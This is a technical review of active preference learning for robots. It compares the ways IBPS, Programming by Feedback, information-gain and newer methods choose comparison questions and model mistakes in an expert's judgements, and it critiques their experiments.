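Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms also assume that a trajectory never ends, but the expert watches one of limited length. It has to be long enough for the steps after the cutoff to be negligible. For the physical robot, with 80 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, those missing steps would carry about 1.7% of the total discounted weight.

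The search is fast only if each reinforcement-learning problem is easy, because ten restarts of up to ten rounds each can require solving close to a hundred such problems between two questions. Optimising EPU directly would have been much slower, since scoring one pair would have required solving two control problems. The search was practical for a robot with 16 states and a known table of transition probabilities. But Akrour (2024) points out in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that solving even one problem between questions is hard when the policy is a deep neural network, because training can take hours or days. Many deep-learning methods therefore choose their questions from stored trajectories, and by his account they need 500 or more judgements.

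### Keeping the best trajectory in the pair

The guarantee for q assumes that the learner can choose both trajectories. IBPS always uses u_t as one of them, so the learner needs to find only one policy. Akrour and colleagues accept that the best question may not contain u_t.

In the example, this restriction loses more expected utility than noise could. Without a question, the learner would return policy 2, with an expected utility of 0.803. Comparing policy 3 with u_t raises the expected utility of the returned policy to 0.867, allowing for the expert's mistakes. Policies 1 and 3 have the highest EUS_NL of any pair, and comparing them would raise the expected utility to 0.905. The difference of 0.038 exceeds L, which is 0.0255 here. Policy 3 isn't even the best policy to compare with u_t, since policy 1 would give 0.878. The equivalence between good recommendations and good questions therefore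 no longer holds once one trajectory is fixed.

A weaker guarantee still holds among pairs that include u_t: the pair with the highest EUS_NL has an EUS_N within L of the best. Ignoring noise when choosing among these pairs therefore lowers EUS_N only slightly, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the chosen question compares with all the questions the learner could have asked.

Akrour and colleagues justify the restriction with the 75% guarantee for greedy choice. They argue that u_t can replace the greedy method's first choice because the expert preferred it to everything else she has seen, so its expected utility should be high. That argument is weak early in a run, when she has seen only poor trajectories. In the example, u_t has an expected utility of 0.680, well below that of policy 2. The 75% guarantee also assumes that utilities are non-negative, but the weights in IBPS can be negative.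 In the 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues left the size of the loss to later work.

Keeping a good option in the comparison has better support. In a one-dimensional test, a learner that could choose both options by the noiseless criterion had found the optimum after ten questions and was comparing it with alternatives. *qEUBO* contrasts this with qEI, a criterion that measures improvement over a fixed number instead of over the utility of another option. A qEI learner tends to leave its best option out of the comparison once it has a good estimate of that option's value. On one four-option problem, it never learns whether the alternatives are better, however many questions it asks. *qEUBO* also notes that Nielsen and colleagues had used the same rule as IBPS, with the previously preferred option fixed, to adjust hearing aids.

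### The policy that the learner returns

When the questions end, the learner returns the policy that is best under the posterior mean weights w̄. The noise model affects this choice only through the posterior, because the expert doesn't have to compare trajectories when the robot runs the policy. She benefits from the robot's behaviour according to her utility, whether or not she could distinguish it from slightly worse behaviour.

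Maximising the chance that the expert answers "better" would be a different problem. If two policies both beat u_t by more than M under every likely w, the expert would approve of either with certainty, so this criterion would not favour the better one.

In the example, the learner shows policy 3 but would return policy 2 if the expert stopped now. Policy 2 is a safe compromise that scores higher than u_t under all three candidates, so if the learner asked the expert to compare it with u_t, neither answer would change what the learner returns. If the expert judges policy 3 better than u_t, the learner should return policy 3. If she judges it worse, A becomes the most likely candidate, and the learner should return policy 1, which she has never seen.

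### How far the guarantee reaches

As with logistic noise, the guarantee is weaker when there is less to gain from a question. In the example, the best question raises expected utility by 0.102, and L is a quarter of that, or 0.0255. A learner free to choose both trajectories would therefore be sure of about three quarters of the possible gain. If the best question were worth less than L, the learner could ask one that is worth nothing without violating the guarantee.

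This is likely to happen late in a run. Suppose two candidates remain, each with probability one half, and they disagree about a pair whose margin is 0.02 under either one. An error-free answer would raise expected utility by 0.01. With M = 0.5, the expert errs 42% of the time at that margin, so her answer raises it by only 0.0017. Noise removes more than four fifths of the question's value, and the bound is far too loose to reveal this loss. Little utility is at stake by then, but the learner may use up many of the expert's answers on such pairs. A learner that modelled the noise in the next answer could look for a pair on which the same two candidates disagree by a wider margin.

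The derivation also assumes that mistakes become impossible at a margin of M. An expert who touches the wrong sensor one time in 20 can make a mistake at any margin. When the features are shares of time and sum to one, a margin can reach √2, so these slips can add up to 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.07, to the loss, which is nearly three times L for M = 0.5. We could add this amount to the bound, but such slips do more harm in the update.

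Finally, EPU looks only one question ahead. A question that is within L of the best by this measure may still be a poor start to a series of twenty, and we can't learn anything about the final policy by adding up L over the rounds. *qEUBO* proves that, for a finite set of options, the expected regret of a learner that chooses pairs by the noiseless criterion falls to zero faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows. The theorem allows the expert to err, but assumes that her probability of being right stays above some fixed level greater than one half.

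The proof tracks the learner's uncertainty about how the options rank, measured by the entropy of its belief. Each question lowers the expected entropy by at least an amount proportional to the probability that the learner's current favourite is not the best option. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the sum of these probabilities over the whole run is finite.

IBPS does not meet the theorem's conditions. It fixes u_t as one member of every pair, and its posterior covers the whole sphere, so two trajectories can be arbitrarily close in utility and the expert's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to one half. Still, the theorem shows that a learner can treat the next answer as error-free and still eventually find the best option.

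In simulations with moderate logistic noise, the noiseless criterion beat all the alternatives on five of six test problems when the learner asked about pairs. The alternatives included random questions, qEI and a criterion based on information gain, but not a version of the noiseless criterion that allowed for noise. These tests therefore don't measure how much the learner loses by ignoring noise when it chooses a question. Akrour and colleagues proposed to study that loss and to optimise EUS_N directly with a black-box optimiser, which needs only the score of each policy it tries. A fairer test would compare the noiseless choice with the pair that has the highest EPU_N, on a problem small enough for the learner to compute both.

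## Experiments with robots and simulated experts

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested IBPS in 2013 on a small robot and in a simulated grid world. In 2014, they and Souplet tested *Programming by Feedback* on the grid world, two balancing tasks and a humanoid robot. The experiments measured how many judgements a learner needs, and those in the grid world also tested what happens when the learner underestimates the expert.

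### An e-puck robot taught by its designers

The physical robot in the 2013 trial was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera. Its task was based on docking, in which the robots of a swarm line up precisely and join together. In the simplified version, a single e-puck had to reach a stationary robot whose lights were on. Akrour and colleagues reduced each camera image to one of 16 states. Fifteen of these combined five distances with three directions, and the last meant the target was out of sight. The robot had five actions: staying still, turning left or turning right for one time step, and moving forwards or backwards for three. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are 5^16 possible policies, or about 150 billion.

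The robot ran each policy for 80 steps, then the expert gave an answer through the robot's sensors and put the robot back at the start. The learner used M = 1/2 and 50,000 particles. The experts were the researchers.

After five judgements, the policies from all five runs reached the goal. In one run, the expert made a mistake at the third judgement, preferring a trajectory that spent much less time at the goal. The average weight of the "out of sight" state then rose above all the others, which misdirected the robot's policy. The learner recovered one judgement later.

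The mistake must have been small enough to be possible under the ridge model. If the expert cared only about time at the goal, the margin between two trajectories would be the difference in their shares of discounted time there. If one trajectory never reached the goal, the margin would be at least M only if the other arrived within about 13 steps and stayed. Preferring the failed trajectory would have permanently ruled out the expert's true weights only in that case.

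The learner succeeded without precise weights. In the run with the mistake, the average weights of all 16 states stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 through seven judgements. Their vector w̄ therefore had a length of at most 0.4, whereas certainty about w would give a length of one. Some states between the start and the goal gained weight at first and lost it later. This makes sense, because reaching them is an improvement only until the robot can reach the goal itself.

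The published accounts of these runs differ. Only *On-board Robot Interactive Training* includes the "neither" answer. It also reports a drop in average performance at the sixth step and attributes it to the expert's mistake, but a mistake at the third judgement that the learner overcame at the fourth doesn't obviously explain that drop. Akrour and colleagues describe the docking task as easy because the robot can reach the target without ever losing sight of it. The trial shows that the learner can recover from a real mistake, but one mistake isn't enough to show how often it would.

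### A grid world with an adjustable expert

The grid world has 25 states in a five-by-five square. The robot starts in the centre and has to reach the top right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and each attempted move fails half the time. The true weights are largest at the goal and halve with every step away from it.

A simulated expert judged the trajectories by these weights and made mistakes according to the ridge model. Akrour and colleagues varied both M_E, the expert's actual value of M, and M_A, the value that the learner assumed. A larger M_E meant more mistakes. Each could be 1/4, 1/2 or 1, but M_A was never smaller than M_E, which left six combinations. The researchers averaged the results over 21 runs of 60 judgements.

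The speed of learning depended mainly on M_E and less on M_A. For example, the learner converged faster with a good expert and a badly wrong noise model (M_E = 1/4, M_A = 1) than with a worse expert and the right noise model (M_E = M_A = 1/2). Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, add that in the short run a learner does better if it trusts a mildly unreliable expert than if it distrusts a more reliable one. If they mean the same two combinations, the learner that trusts its expert does better at first, but the one with the better expert later overtakes it.

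We can estimate how hard the expert's comparisons were. If the features are shares of discounted time, as in the e-puck trial, and we scale the true weights to length one, the goal has a weight of 0.75 and the starting state 0.047. The table compares trajectories that spend all their time in one state, ignoring the steps needed to get there.

| Comparison | Margin | Chance of a mistake, M_E = 1/4 | Chance of a mistake, M_E = 1 |
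|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, or one step nearer the goal | 0.047 | 25% | 40% |
| Two steps from the goal, or one step | 0.188 | 2% | 25% |
| One step from the goal, or at the goal | 0.375 | 0 | 13% |

Even a fairly reliable expert often makes mistakes about trajectories near the start, because the weights there are nearly equal. With M_E = 1, she can get any comparison wrong, since no two trajectories differ by more than 0.75. This agrees with Akrour and colleagues' finding that the start of a run was the hardest stage.

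### Why distrust leads to more mistakes

With M_E fixed at 1/4, the simulated expert unexpectedly made more mistakes when the learner underestimated its reliability (M_A = 1) than when the learner assumed the correct value. Sebag and colleagues point out that this cannot be a psychological effect, because the expert was a program. Its chance of a mistake depended only on the margin, so the learner must have been showing it closer pairs.

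A larger M_A makes each update weaker. Suppose one candidate gives a pair a margin of 0.075 and another gives it −0.075. One answer multiplies the odds between them by 4.9 with M_A = 1/4, but by only 1.7 with M_A = 1, so the learner needs about three answers to learn as much as it would have from one. In the meantime it keeps showing poor trajectories, which are the hardest to compare in the grid world.

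The noiseless criterion favours pairs with large margins, but it measures those margins under the learner's belief. When that belief is vague, a new trajectory can score well because it visits very different states from the best one so far, even if the expert values all those states about equally. The margin under her true weights is then small, so she is likely to make a mistake, which slows the learner further. With trust, the learner improves sooner, so the margins grow and the expert makes fewer mistakes.

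The size of this effect probably depends on the task. In this grid world, the differences in utility double with each step towards the goal, so a faster learner soon reaches pairs that are easy to judge. If every step were worth the same, progress would not make the comparisons easier in this way.

The 2014 paper by Akrour and colleagues gives only one comparison to support its claim that distrust increases the number of mistakes whatever the expert's true reliability. Its plot of mistakes shows four of the six combinations, and only two of those have the same M_E, which is 1/4.

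These runs also don't show that more trust is always better, because the most trusting learner assumed exactly the right value, M_A = M_E. When M_E is 1, the expert misjudges the last pair in the table 13% of the time, and a learner that assumed M_A = 1/4 would have ruled out her true weights after a single such mistake. In her 2013 talk, Sebag summed up the lesson as "a bit of care is helpful; not too much". The grid world results support the warning against too much care, but no run shows how much worse the learner would have done with too little.

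### Cart-pole, bicycle and Nao

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues repeated the grid-world experiment, this time with a transition model that the learner estimated from 1,000 random moves. The robot reached the target behaviour after about 30 judgements. They considered this slow and blamed the features, which record the time spent in each state but not which states are neighbours. The learner therefore must learn each state's weight separately, even though adjacent states have similar values.

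They also tried three new tasks.

| Task | Expert's feedback | Runs | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Simulated | 48 | About 2 |
| Bicycle | Simulated | 21 | About 15 |
| Nao, 13 states | On the robot | 5 | 10 |
| Nao, 20 states | On the robot | 5 | 24 |

In the cart-pole task, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Nine features measured how much discounted time the pole spent near different combinations of angle and speed. The simulated expert preferred the trajectory that lasted longer, except when it made a mistake. About two judgements were enough for every combination of M_E and M_A, and the feature nearest the balanced position received the largest weight.

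This is weak evidence that the method tolerates noise. With only two judgements, mistakes have little chance to accumulate. The vertical axis of the published plot also starts at 0.65, so if the axis was fitted to the data, the average policy already kept the pole balanced about two-thirds of the time at the first judgement. The learner had also estimated its transition model from 33,000 recorded moves, so it needed the judgements only to learn the goal.

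Akrour and colleagues used the bicycle task to test a larger space of policies. The policy, a neural network with 210 weights, controlled the torque on the handlebars and the rider's position on the saddle. They first tried least-squares policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it didn't find a decent policy with the learned utility. When they switched to CMA-ES, a black-box optimiser, the learner needed about 15 judgements on average.

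Akrour and colleagues call this result, for M_E = M_A = 1, the "low noise" setting and write that performance degrades gracefully as the noise increases. But a larger M means more noise, and 1 is the largest value in any of their experiments. The plot they cite shows only the curve for M_E = M_A = 1. They repeated the "low noise" label on their conference poster, and it appears again in the 2015 slides.

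If the label is a slip, the learner solved the task with the least reliable expert they simulated, which would be a better result than they claimed. But M = 1 may really have been low for this task. The effect of M depends on the scale of the features, which the paper doesn't give for the bicycle. Most policies either fell within 300 steps or stayed up for all 30,000, so many comparisons could have had very large margins. No published curve shows how performance changes with noise on this task.

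The Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, had to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, with three possible actions and trajectories of ten steps. It needed ten judgements with 13 states and 24 with 20 states, though the 2015 slides give 12 and 25. The 20-state task was also harder because its shortest route to the target took ten actions, the full length of a trajectory, so one wrong move was enough to miss the target. The shortest route in the 13-state task took five. Akrour and colleagues don't say who judged the Nao's trajectories or how many of the judgements were mistaken, but the poster reports that all the experts made mistakes, including the researchers.

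### A loose comparison with Wilson and colleagues

Akrour and colleagues compared their cart-pole and bicycle results with an earlier Bayesian method, from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). That method keeps a posterior over the policy's parameters instead of over utility weights. The expert has a target policy in mind. She watches two short clips that begin in the same state and chooses the one closer to what her policy would have done. The learner models her mistakes with a Gaussian curve.

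Wilson and colleagues tested two ways of choosing questions, both of which account for the expert's noise. In query by disagreement, the learner draws a starting state and draws two policies from its posterior. It shows the expert the policies' clips only if the clips differ by at least the margin at which the expert would be right 95% of the time. If it finds no such pair, it uses the pair that differed most. In expected belief change, the learner generates a set of pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most. It weights the two possible answers by their predicted probabilities, which include the chance of a mistake.

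Akrour and colleagues report that *Programming by Feedback* needed 2 questions for the cart-pole and 15 for the bicycle, while Wilson and colleagues' learner needed about 15 and 20. Akrour and colleagues attribute the improvement on the bicycle to learning a utility over trajectories, which had a fifth as many parameters as the policy the other learner inferred.

That explanation may be correct, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to test it. One difference is how much the expert has to watch to answer each question, and the older method may well require her to watch fewer steps overall. Wilson and colleagues' cart-pole clips lasted 10 or 20 steps (their paper gives both figures), so 15 questions would require her to watch 300 to 600 steps. In *Programming by Feedback*, two judgements involve three trajectories of up to 3,000 steps each, or up to 9,000 in total. For the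 bicycle, 20 pairs of 300-step clips come to 12,000 steps, while 16 full trajectories could come to 480,000, although the total would be much lower if policies fell early.

The tasks were also different. Wilson and colleagues' learner had to keep the cart near the middle as well as balance the pole, and its bicycle had five possible actions, whereas the later bicycle had a continuous range. Wilson and colleagues could start a simulation in any state, and they helped their learner by starting the bicycle nearly upright. Akrour and colleagues helped theirs by supplying features that made good balancing easy to express. The simulated experts judged by different standards, and nobody set their error rates to be equal.

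For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues found that random questions did almost as well as chosen ones, so a difference between 15 and 20 is weak evidence of which selection method is better. Their results for a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill are more informative. As in the grid world, the learner needed many more answers when it asked poor questions, and it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. The random pairs were often hard to tell apart, and later ones tended to resemble earlier ones.

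### The missing comparisons

None of these experiments isolates the effect of modelling noise. A direct test would compare four learners on the same task: one that models noise in both the update and the choice of question, one that models it only in the update, one only in the choice of question, and one in neither. All the IBPS and *Programming by Feedback* runs used the second type.

According to its introduction, the 2013 paper discusses the expert's errors "with and without noise modelling", but it contains no run with a noiseless posterior. The closest experiment is an earlier grid-world test in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, where the simulated expert made no mistakes but the learner still allowed for them. Akrour and colleagues also write there that trials of APRIL on robots had shown that noise could not be ignored, but they give no figures from those trials.

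The experiments also never used EUS_N in place of EUS_NL, so the main support for using the noiseless criterion is the proof that it loses at most L. The experiments show only that a learner using it can succeed. No learner asked random questions either, so we can't tell how much the criterion contributed. The missing runs would have taken little compute in the grid world.

The simulated experts also suited the method unusually well. Their mistakes followed the ridge model, and even when the learner had the wrong M, it still used the right kind of curve and a limit that was never too low. The robot trials with human experts could have tested those assumptions, but there were only five runs with the e-puck and five for each Nao task, and the e-puck's experts had designed the algorithm. In 2024, Akrour noted that most research on preference-based learning still relied on simulated users, and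 that researchers knew little about how closely they resembled real ones.

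## Questions chosen for information gain

IBPS accounts for the expert's mistakes when it updates on an answer, but not when it chooses a question. Much current research on robot preference learning accounts for them in both steps. The learners in this research usually ask the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about w, a criterion that fails without a noise model.

### What the criterion measures

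As before, the learner multiplies its belief in each w by the probability of the expert's answer under that w, usually taken from the logistic curve. Many of these learners, including *CRED*, let w have any length up to one. A shorter w is equivalent to a less reliable expert, so these learners, unlike IBPS, can learn something about her reliability from her answers.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the pair with the highest mutual information between the answer and w:

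information gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the expert says "better" with probability p, the entropy of her answer is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). The entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain.

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the expert's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew w, averaged over its current belief about w. This remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the expert's answers, so resolving it teaches the learner nothing about w. The difference between the two terms is how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the learner's belief about w. A pair of trajectories scores well if different candidate values of w confidently predict different answers.

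### Why the noise cannot be dropped

If the expert never errs, w determines her answer and the second term is zero. The criterion is then highest for any pair that splits the belief evenly, even if the two trajectories barely differ.

In the three-candidate example, the belief after two correct judgements is 0.224 in A, 0.569 in B and 0.207 in C. The first pair has u−u′ = (−0.1, 0.2), with margins of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 under A, B and C. Without noise, the expert says "better" with probability 0.776, and the information gain is 0.77 bits. Under the ridge model with M = 0.5, that probability is 0.669. The first term is then 0.92 and the second 0.74, so the information gain is 0.18 bits.

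If the difference between the trajectories is a hundred times smaller, B and C still favour u and A still favours u′, so the noiseless score stays at 0.77. But under the ridge model, every candidate gives "better" a probability within 0.013 of one half, and the information gain is only about 0.0001 bits. A learner that ignored the noise could use all its questions on pairs that the expert cannot tell apart.

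The noiseless EUS does not have this problem, because the expected improvement over u′ shrinks along with the margins, from 0.098 to 0.00098. Information gain can penalise near ties only through the noise model.

Information gain therefore has no useful bound like L. If a pair of nearly identical trajectories splits the belief evenly, the noiseless score is one bit, the maximum for a two-way answer, but the true value is close to zero.

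### The move away from volume removal

Before 2019, many robot learners chose questions by volume removal. If the learner multiplies its belief by the probability of an answer and doesn't rescale, the total shrinks from 1 to P(answer). Volume removal maximises the expected shrinkage, which for a pair is

1 − P(better)² − P(worse)²

The noise model affects this formula through the predicted probabilities, but the formula does not subtract the expert's own uncertainty. Volume removal therefore ranks the two pairs in the example in the wrong order.

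| Criterion | Original pair | Difference shrunk a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain without noise | 0.77 bits | 0.77 bits |
| Information gain, ridge model | 0.18 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| Volume removal, ridge model | 0.443 | 0.500 |
| Expected improvement without noise | 0.098 | 0.00098 |

Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical trajectories achieve the highest possible volume removal. (One line of the proof averages the squared probabilities in the wrong order, but the theorem holds either way.) They suggest that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best pair got stuck on other, more useful pairs. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

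In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random reward functions and logistic answers, information gain learned the direction of w faster than volume removal in every task and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. However, its rate of wrong answers was only slightly lower than that of random questions, so a large part of its advantage came from volume removal's tendency to choose near ties.

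They also ran a study with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 on a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant on the two simulated tasks. On those two tasks, they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from information-gain questions (p < 0.05). Both methods used the same logistic model, so these results show the benefit of subtracting the expert's uncertainty, but don't compare a learner that models noise with one that ignores it.

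In some simulations, the expert could also answer "about equal". The probability of that answer is (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second), where δ is now the smallest difference the expert can perceive. Unlike with the "neither" answer in MAY, the probabilities add up to one, because the model lowers the chance of the other two answers. With δ = 1, the expert says "about equal" 46% of the time when the utilities are the same. This option reduced the number of wrong answers under both criteria.

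Bıyık and colleagues first claimed that greedily choosing one question at a time for its information gain would come close to the best possible sequence. The longer paper that followed, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), states that information gain has no such guarantee. The guarantee relies on submodularity, which here means that a question adds less information the more questions the learner has already asked. This is true on average for questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when the learner picks each question based on earlier answers.

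Both papers include a stopping rule with the same weakness. The learner subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. The proof that this is optimal treats later questions as fixed. Suppose that answers are error-free, each question has a penalty of 0.5 bits, one candidate has a probability of 0.9, and four others share the rest equally. The best first question gives 0.47 bits, so the learner stops. But one time in ten, the answer would leave four equally likely candidates, and the next two questions would give one bit each. Continuing therefore has an expected net gain of 0.07 bits.

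### Finding informative pairs

Scoring a pair takes little computation. The learner draws sample vectors from its posterior and computes one probability per sample, which is about as much work as computing EUS_NL. Searching for the best pair is harder, because the score depends on both trajectories at once and has many local optima. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports a study with a Fetch robot in which participants waited about 45 seconds for each volume-removal question, and several complained. To save time in the later comparisons, the researchers generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and scored them all.

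Random pairs may not include the most useful questions. *CRED*, published in March 2026, instead samples many weight vectors from the posterior, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and plans the best trajectory under each. The expert then compares the pair with the highest information gain. The IBPS search also starts from policies that are best under sampled weights.

The learner in *CRED* can also change the scene. An outer search proposes new environments, for example by moving the objects on a table or changing the surface of a road, and repeats the planning step in each. If every route in the current scene crosses grass, comparing them can't reveal much about the user's attitude to grass. A new scene can include a route that avoids it, but each new scene requires solving another set of planning problems, which the researchers list as a limitation.

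The method was tested with ten simulated users, and accuracy was measured by the correlation between the learned and true rewards. The final correlation was 0.998 on a lunar lander, 0.979 on a robot arm and 0.906 on a delivery robot. The average correlation passed 0.95 within four questions on the lander and ten on the arm. A rival method that also used information gain, but picked its questions from random trajectories in random scenes, did as well on the delivery task.

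In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives the median results. The third method showed trajectories from a policy trained on the average weights, with some random variation.

| Method | Correlation, robot arm | Correlation, delivery | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories and scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
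| Average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

All the differences between *CRED* and the other methods were significant except 0.97 versus 0.75. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a coffee cup away from electronics, so that the results could be compared with a known reward.

The ratings for ease also show a limit of the noise model. The first two methods both chose questions by information gain, but participants found the random trajectories harder to compare. A random trajectory may wander and never reach its goal. The logistic curve depends only on the margin, so it cannot represent how hard a trajectory is to understand.

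### Reliability that depends on the question

People may also judge poorly because they can't attend to every feature at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, the robot therefore tells the expert what to look at. It first learns from demonstrations and identifies the features the demonstrator neglected. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks the expert to focus on that.

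The noise model changes with the request. In place of a single γ, each question has a list of reliability parameters, β, one per feature:

P(u preferred) = 1/(1+e^(−s)), where s = Σ β_l w_l (u_l − u′_l)

The robot sets β_l to a positive constant for the features it has mentioned and to zero for the rest. It doesn't estimate these numbers from the answers.

The pair from the second judgement in the three-candidate example has u−u′ = (0.3, −0.1), so u is better by 0.1 under the expert's true weights, B = (0.6, 0.8). If the robot asks her to consider only the second feature, u is worse by 0.08, and she will probably say "worse". The ordinary model would treat this answer as a mistake, but with β = 0 for the first feature, it is the correct answer to the robot's question.

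This also affects which questions the learner chooses. A question comparing two trajectories with the same values on the mentioned features now has zero information gain, however much the trajectories differ elsewhere. The learner's initial belief also steers it towards the neglected features. This belief is narrow for features the learner learned well from the demonstrations, flat for the neglected ones, and concentrated near zero for any that a language model judged irrelevant.

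The experiments used a simulated robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, with one or two neglected features. Compared with a learner that used the demonstrations unaltered, the new starting belief raised the reward of the chosen trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. The requests to focus helped less consistently. When one feature was neglected, they helped at first, but performance later declined. Answers about the distance to a person show how much that distance matters, but not how to balance it against keeping the cup upright.

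Twelve people then answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the new belief and with and without the request. The belief and the request each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier with the request but showed no significant preference among the four conditions, and some disliked having to ignore the other features. The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it didn't test what happens when the robot infers that list incorrectly.

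### Neural-network rewards

To calculate information gain, the learner needs samples from its posterior. This is manageable for a linear utility with 20 weights, but a neural network has thousands or millions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, from September 2026, keeps a posterior over only 200 numbers, z, from which it builds the full set of network weights:

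θ = A z + θ*

This z is a list of parameters, not a margin. The learner trains a network briefly on some initial comparisons and takes the resulting weights as θ*. The columns of the matrix A are the 200 directions in which the weights varied most during that training. The learner's belief about z is a Gaussian distribution, and an extended Kalman filter updates its mean and covariance after each answer. The filter needs only the latest answer, whereas the rival methods retrained on all of them.

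The experiments compared this method with four others on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method used 60 questions about 50-step clips, which a simulated expert answered with logistic noise. The new method predicted held-out answers at least as well as the others overall. It trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of separate networks and over 40 times as fast as a method that sampled the last layer by random walk.

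These experiments also compared information gain, the entropy of the predicted answer, and disagreement between sampled networks as criteria for choosing questions. Information gain was the only criterion with which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. Entropy is only the first term of information gain, so it can favour near ties. Disagreement can too if each network votes for one of the clips, as the paper describes. In the three-candidate example, the variance of these votes is 0.174 for both the original pair and the shrunken one.

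The Kalman-filter learner also matched or beat its rivals when it asked random questions, so well-chosen questions weren't the only source of the improvement. When the answers came from a crowd of human annotators, none of the five methods predicted them well. The researchers attribute this to differences in the annotators' preferences, which a single Gaussian belief cannot represent.

### Knowledge of w or a better policy

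As Vendrov and colleagues pointed out, a question can have positive information gain even if its answer would not change the learner's choice. Suppose the expert's weights are equally likely to be (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.6), and the robot has three policies, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The third has a utility of 0.98 under both candidates, while the others never exceed 0.8. With M = 0.5, comparing the first two gives 0.48 bits of information, but the robot should run the third policy whatever the answer. The EUS_NL score for that pair is 0.8, below the 0.98 the robot can get by running the third policy without asking.

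This waste does not always occur. In the earlier example with u_t and four numbered policies, both criteria select policies 1 and 3 as the best pair to show. If one of the pair must be u_t, as in IBPS, information gain selects policy 1 and EUS_NL selects policy 3, and policy 1 makes the better question.

Choosing questions by information gain can also adapt them to the noise. With the same belief but M = 2 for the next answer, the chosen question changes from policies 1 and 3 to policies 1 and 4, which are further apart under A and C. The new question is also slightly better for the final policy, with an EPU of 0.836 against 0.832. EUS_NL would still select 1 and 3. But this advantage depends on the right noise model. A learner that assumed M = 2 when the expert's actual M was 0.5 would make the same switch and get the worse question. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is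 only as good as its model of the human. With EUS_NL, a wrong noise model can distort the belief, but it does no further harm to the choice of question.

It can be useful to learn w itself. The equivalence between the best recommendation and the best question assumes that the robot could return the trajectories it shows. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the *CRED* method, trained a delivery robot on an invented network of 12 streets, whose lengths, travel times and slopes the learner could change. The robot then had to find routes on real street maps. A good route through the invented network has no value in itself, so EUS is the wrong measure there. The learner would need either information gain or a version of EPU that averages over future environments, though the latter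 would require far more planning.

The computation needed for planning also depends on where the trajectories come from. If they are already stored, the learner can score every pair by either criterion with about the same computation. If the robot has to generate new ones, the noiseless EUS has an advantage because each step of its search is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Information gain does not decompose this way, so *CRED* plans for several sampled weight vectors and considers only the resulting trajectories.

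There is limited direct evidence on which criterion works better. The *qEUBO* tests included an information-based criterion, and the noiseless EUS mostly performed best, but the tests measured how good an option the learner found, which EUS is designed to improve. The robot studies mostly measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, which suits information gain, and neither Bıyık and colleagues nor *CRED* included an expected-utility criterion in their comparisons.

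A method that predicts the expert's answers better does not always produce a better policy. *Subspace Inference* also trained policies on the rewards that each method had learned with information gain. The methods had differed in how well they predicted the expert's answers, but their policies performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly below a policy trained on the true reward. To compare the criteria fairly, researchers would have to give both learners the same posterior and the same candidate trajectories, then measure the utility of each learner's policy.

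## Experts whose mistakes do not fit the noise model

The expert may make more or fewer mistakes than the learner's assumed noise curve predicts. Her mistakes may also follow a pattern that the curve cannot represent, such as a habit of favouring fast movements.

### Noise of the wrong size

Under the logistic model, the odds that the expert picks the better trajectory are e^(γz). Doubling the noise halves γ, which takes the square root of these odds. If she judged a pair correctly 90% of the time, her odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so she is now correct 75% of the time. Accuracy of 99% falls to 91%, and 60% falls to 55%. Halving every utility difference z would have the same effect, because the model contains only the product γz. The same is true of the ridge model, whose probabilities depend only on z/M.

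The learner can't distinguish a careless expert with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences. It has to fix either γ or the length of w and estimate the other. Either choice is harmless when the robot serves one expert, because the same policy is best under w and 2w.

IBPS fixes both, which is riskier. If the expert errs more often than M implies, the learner can't compensate by shortening w. The grid-world experiments didn't test this case, because M_A was never smaller than M_E.

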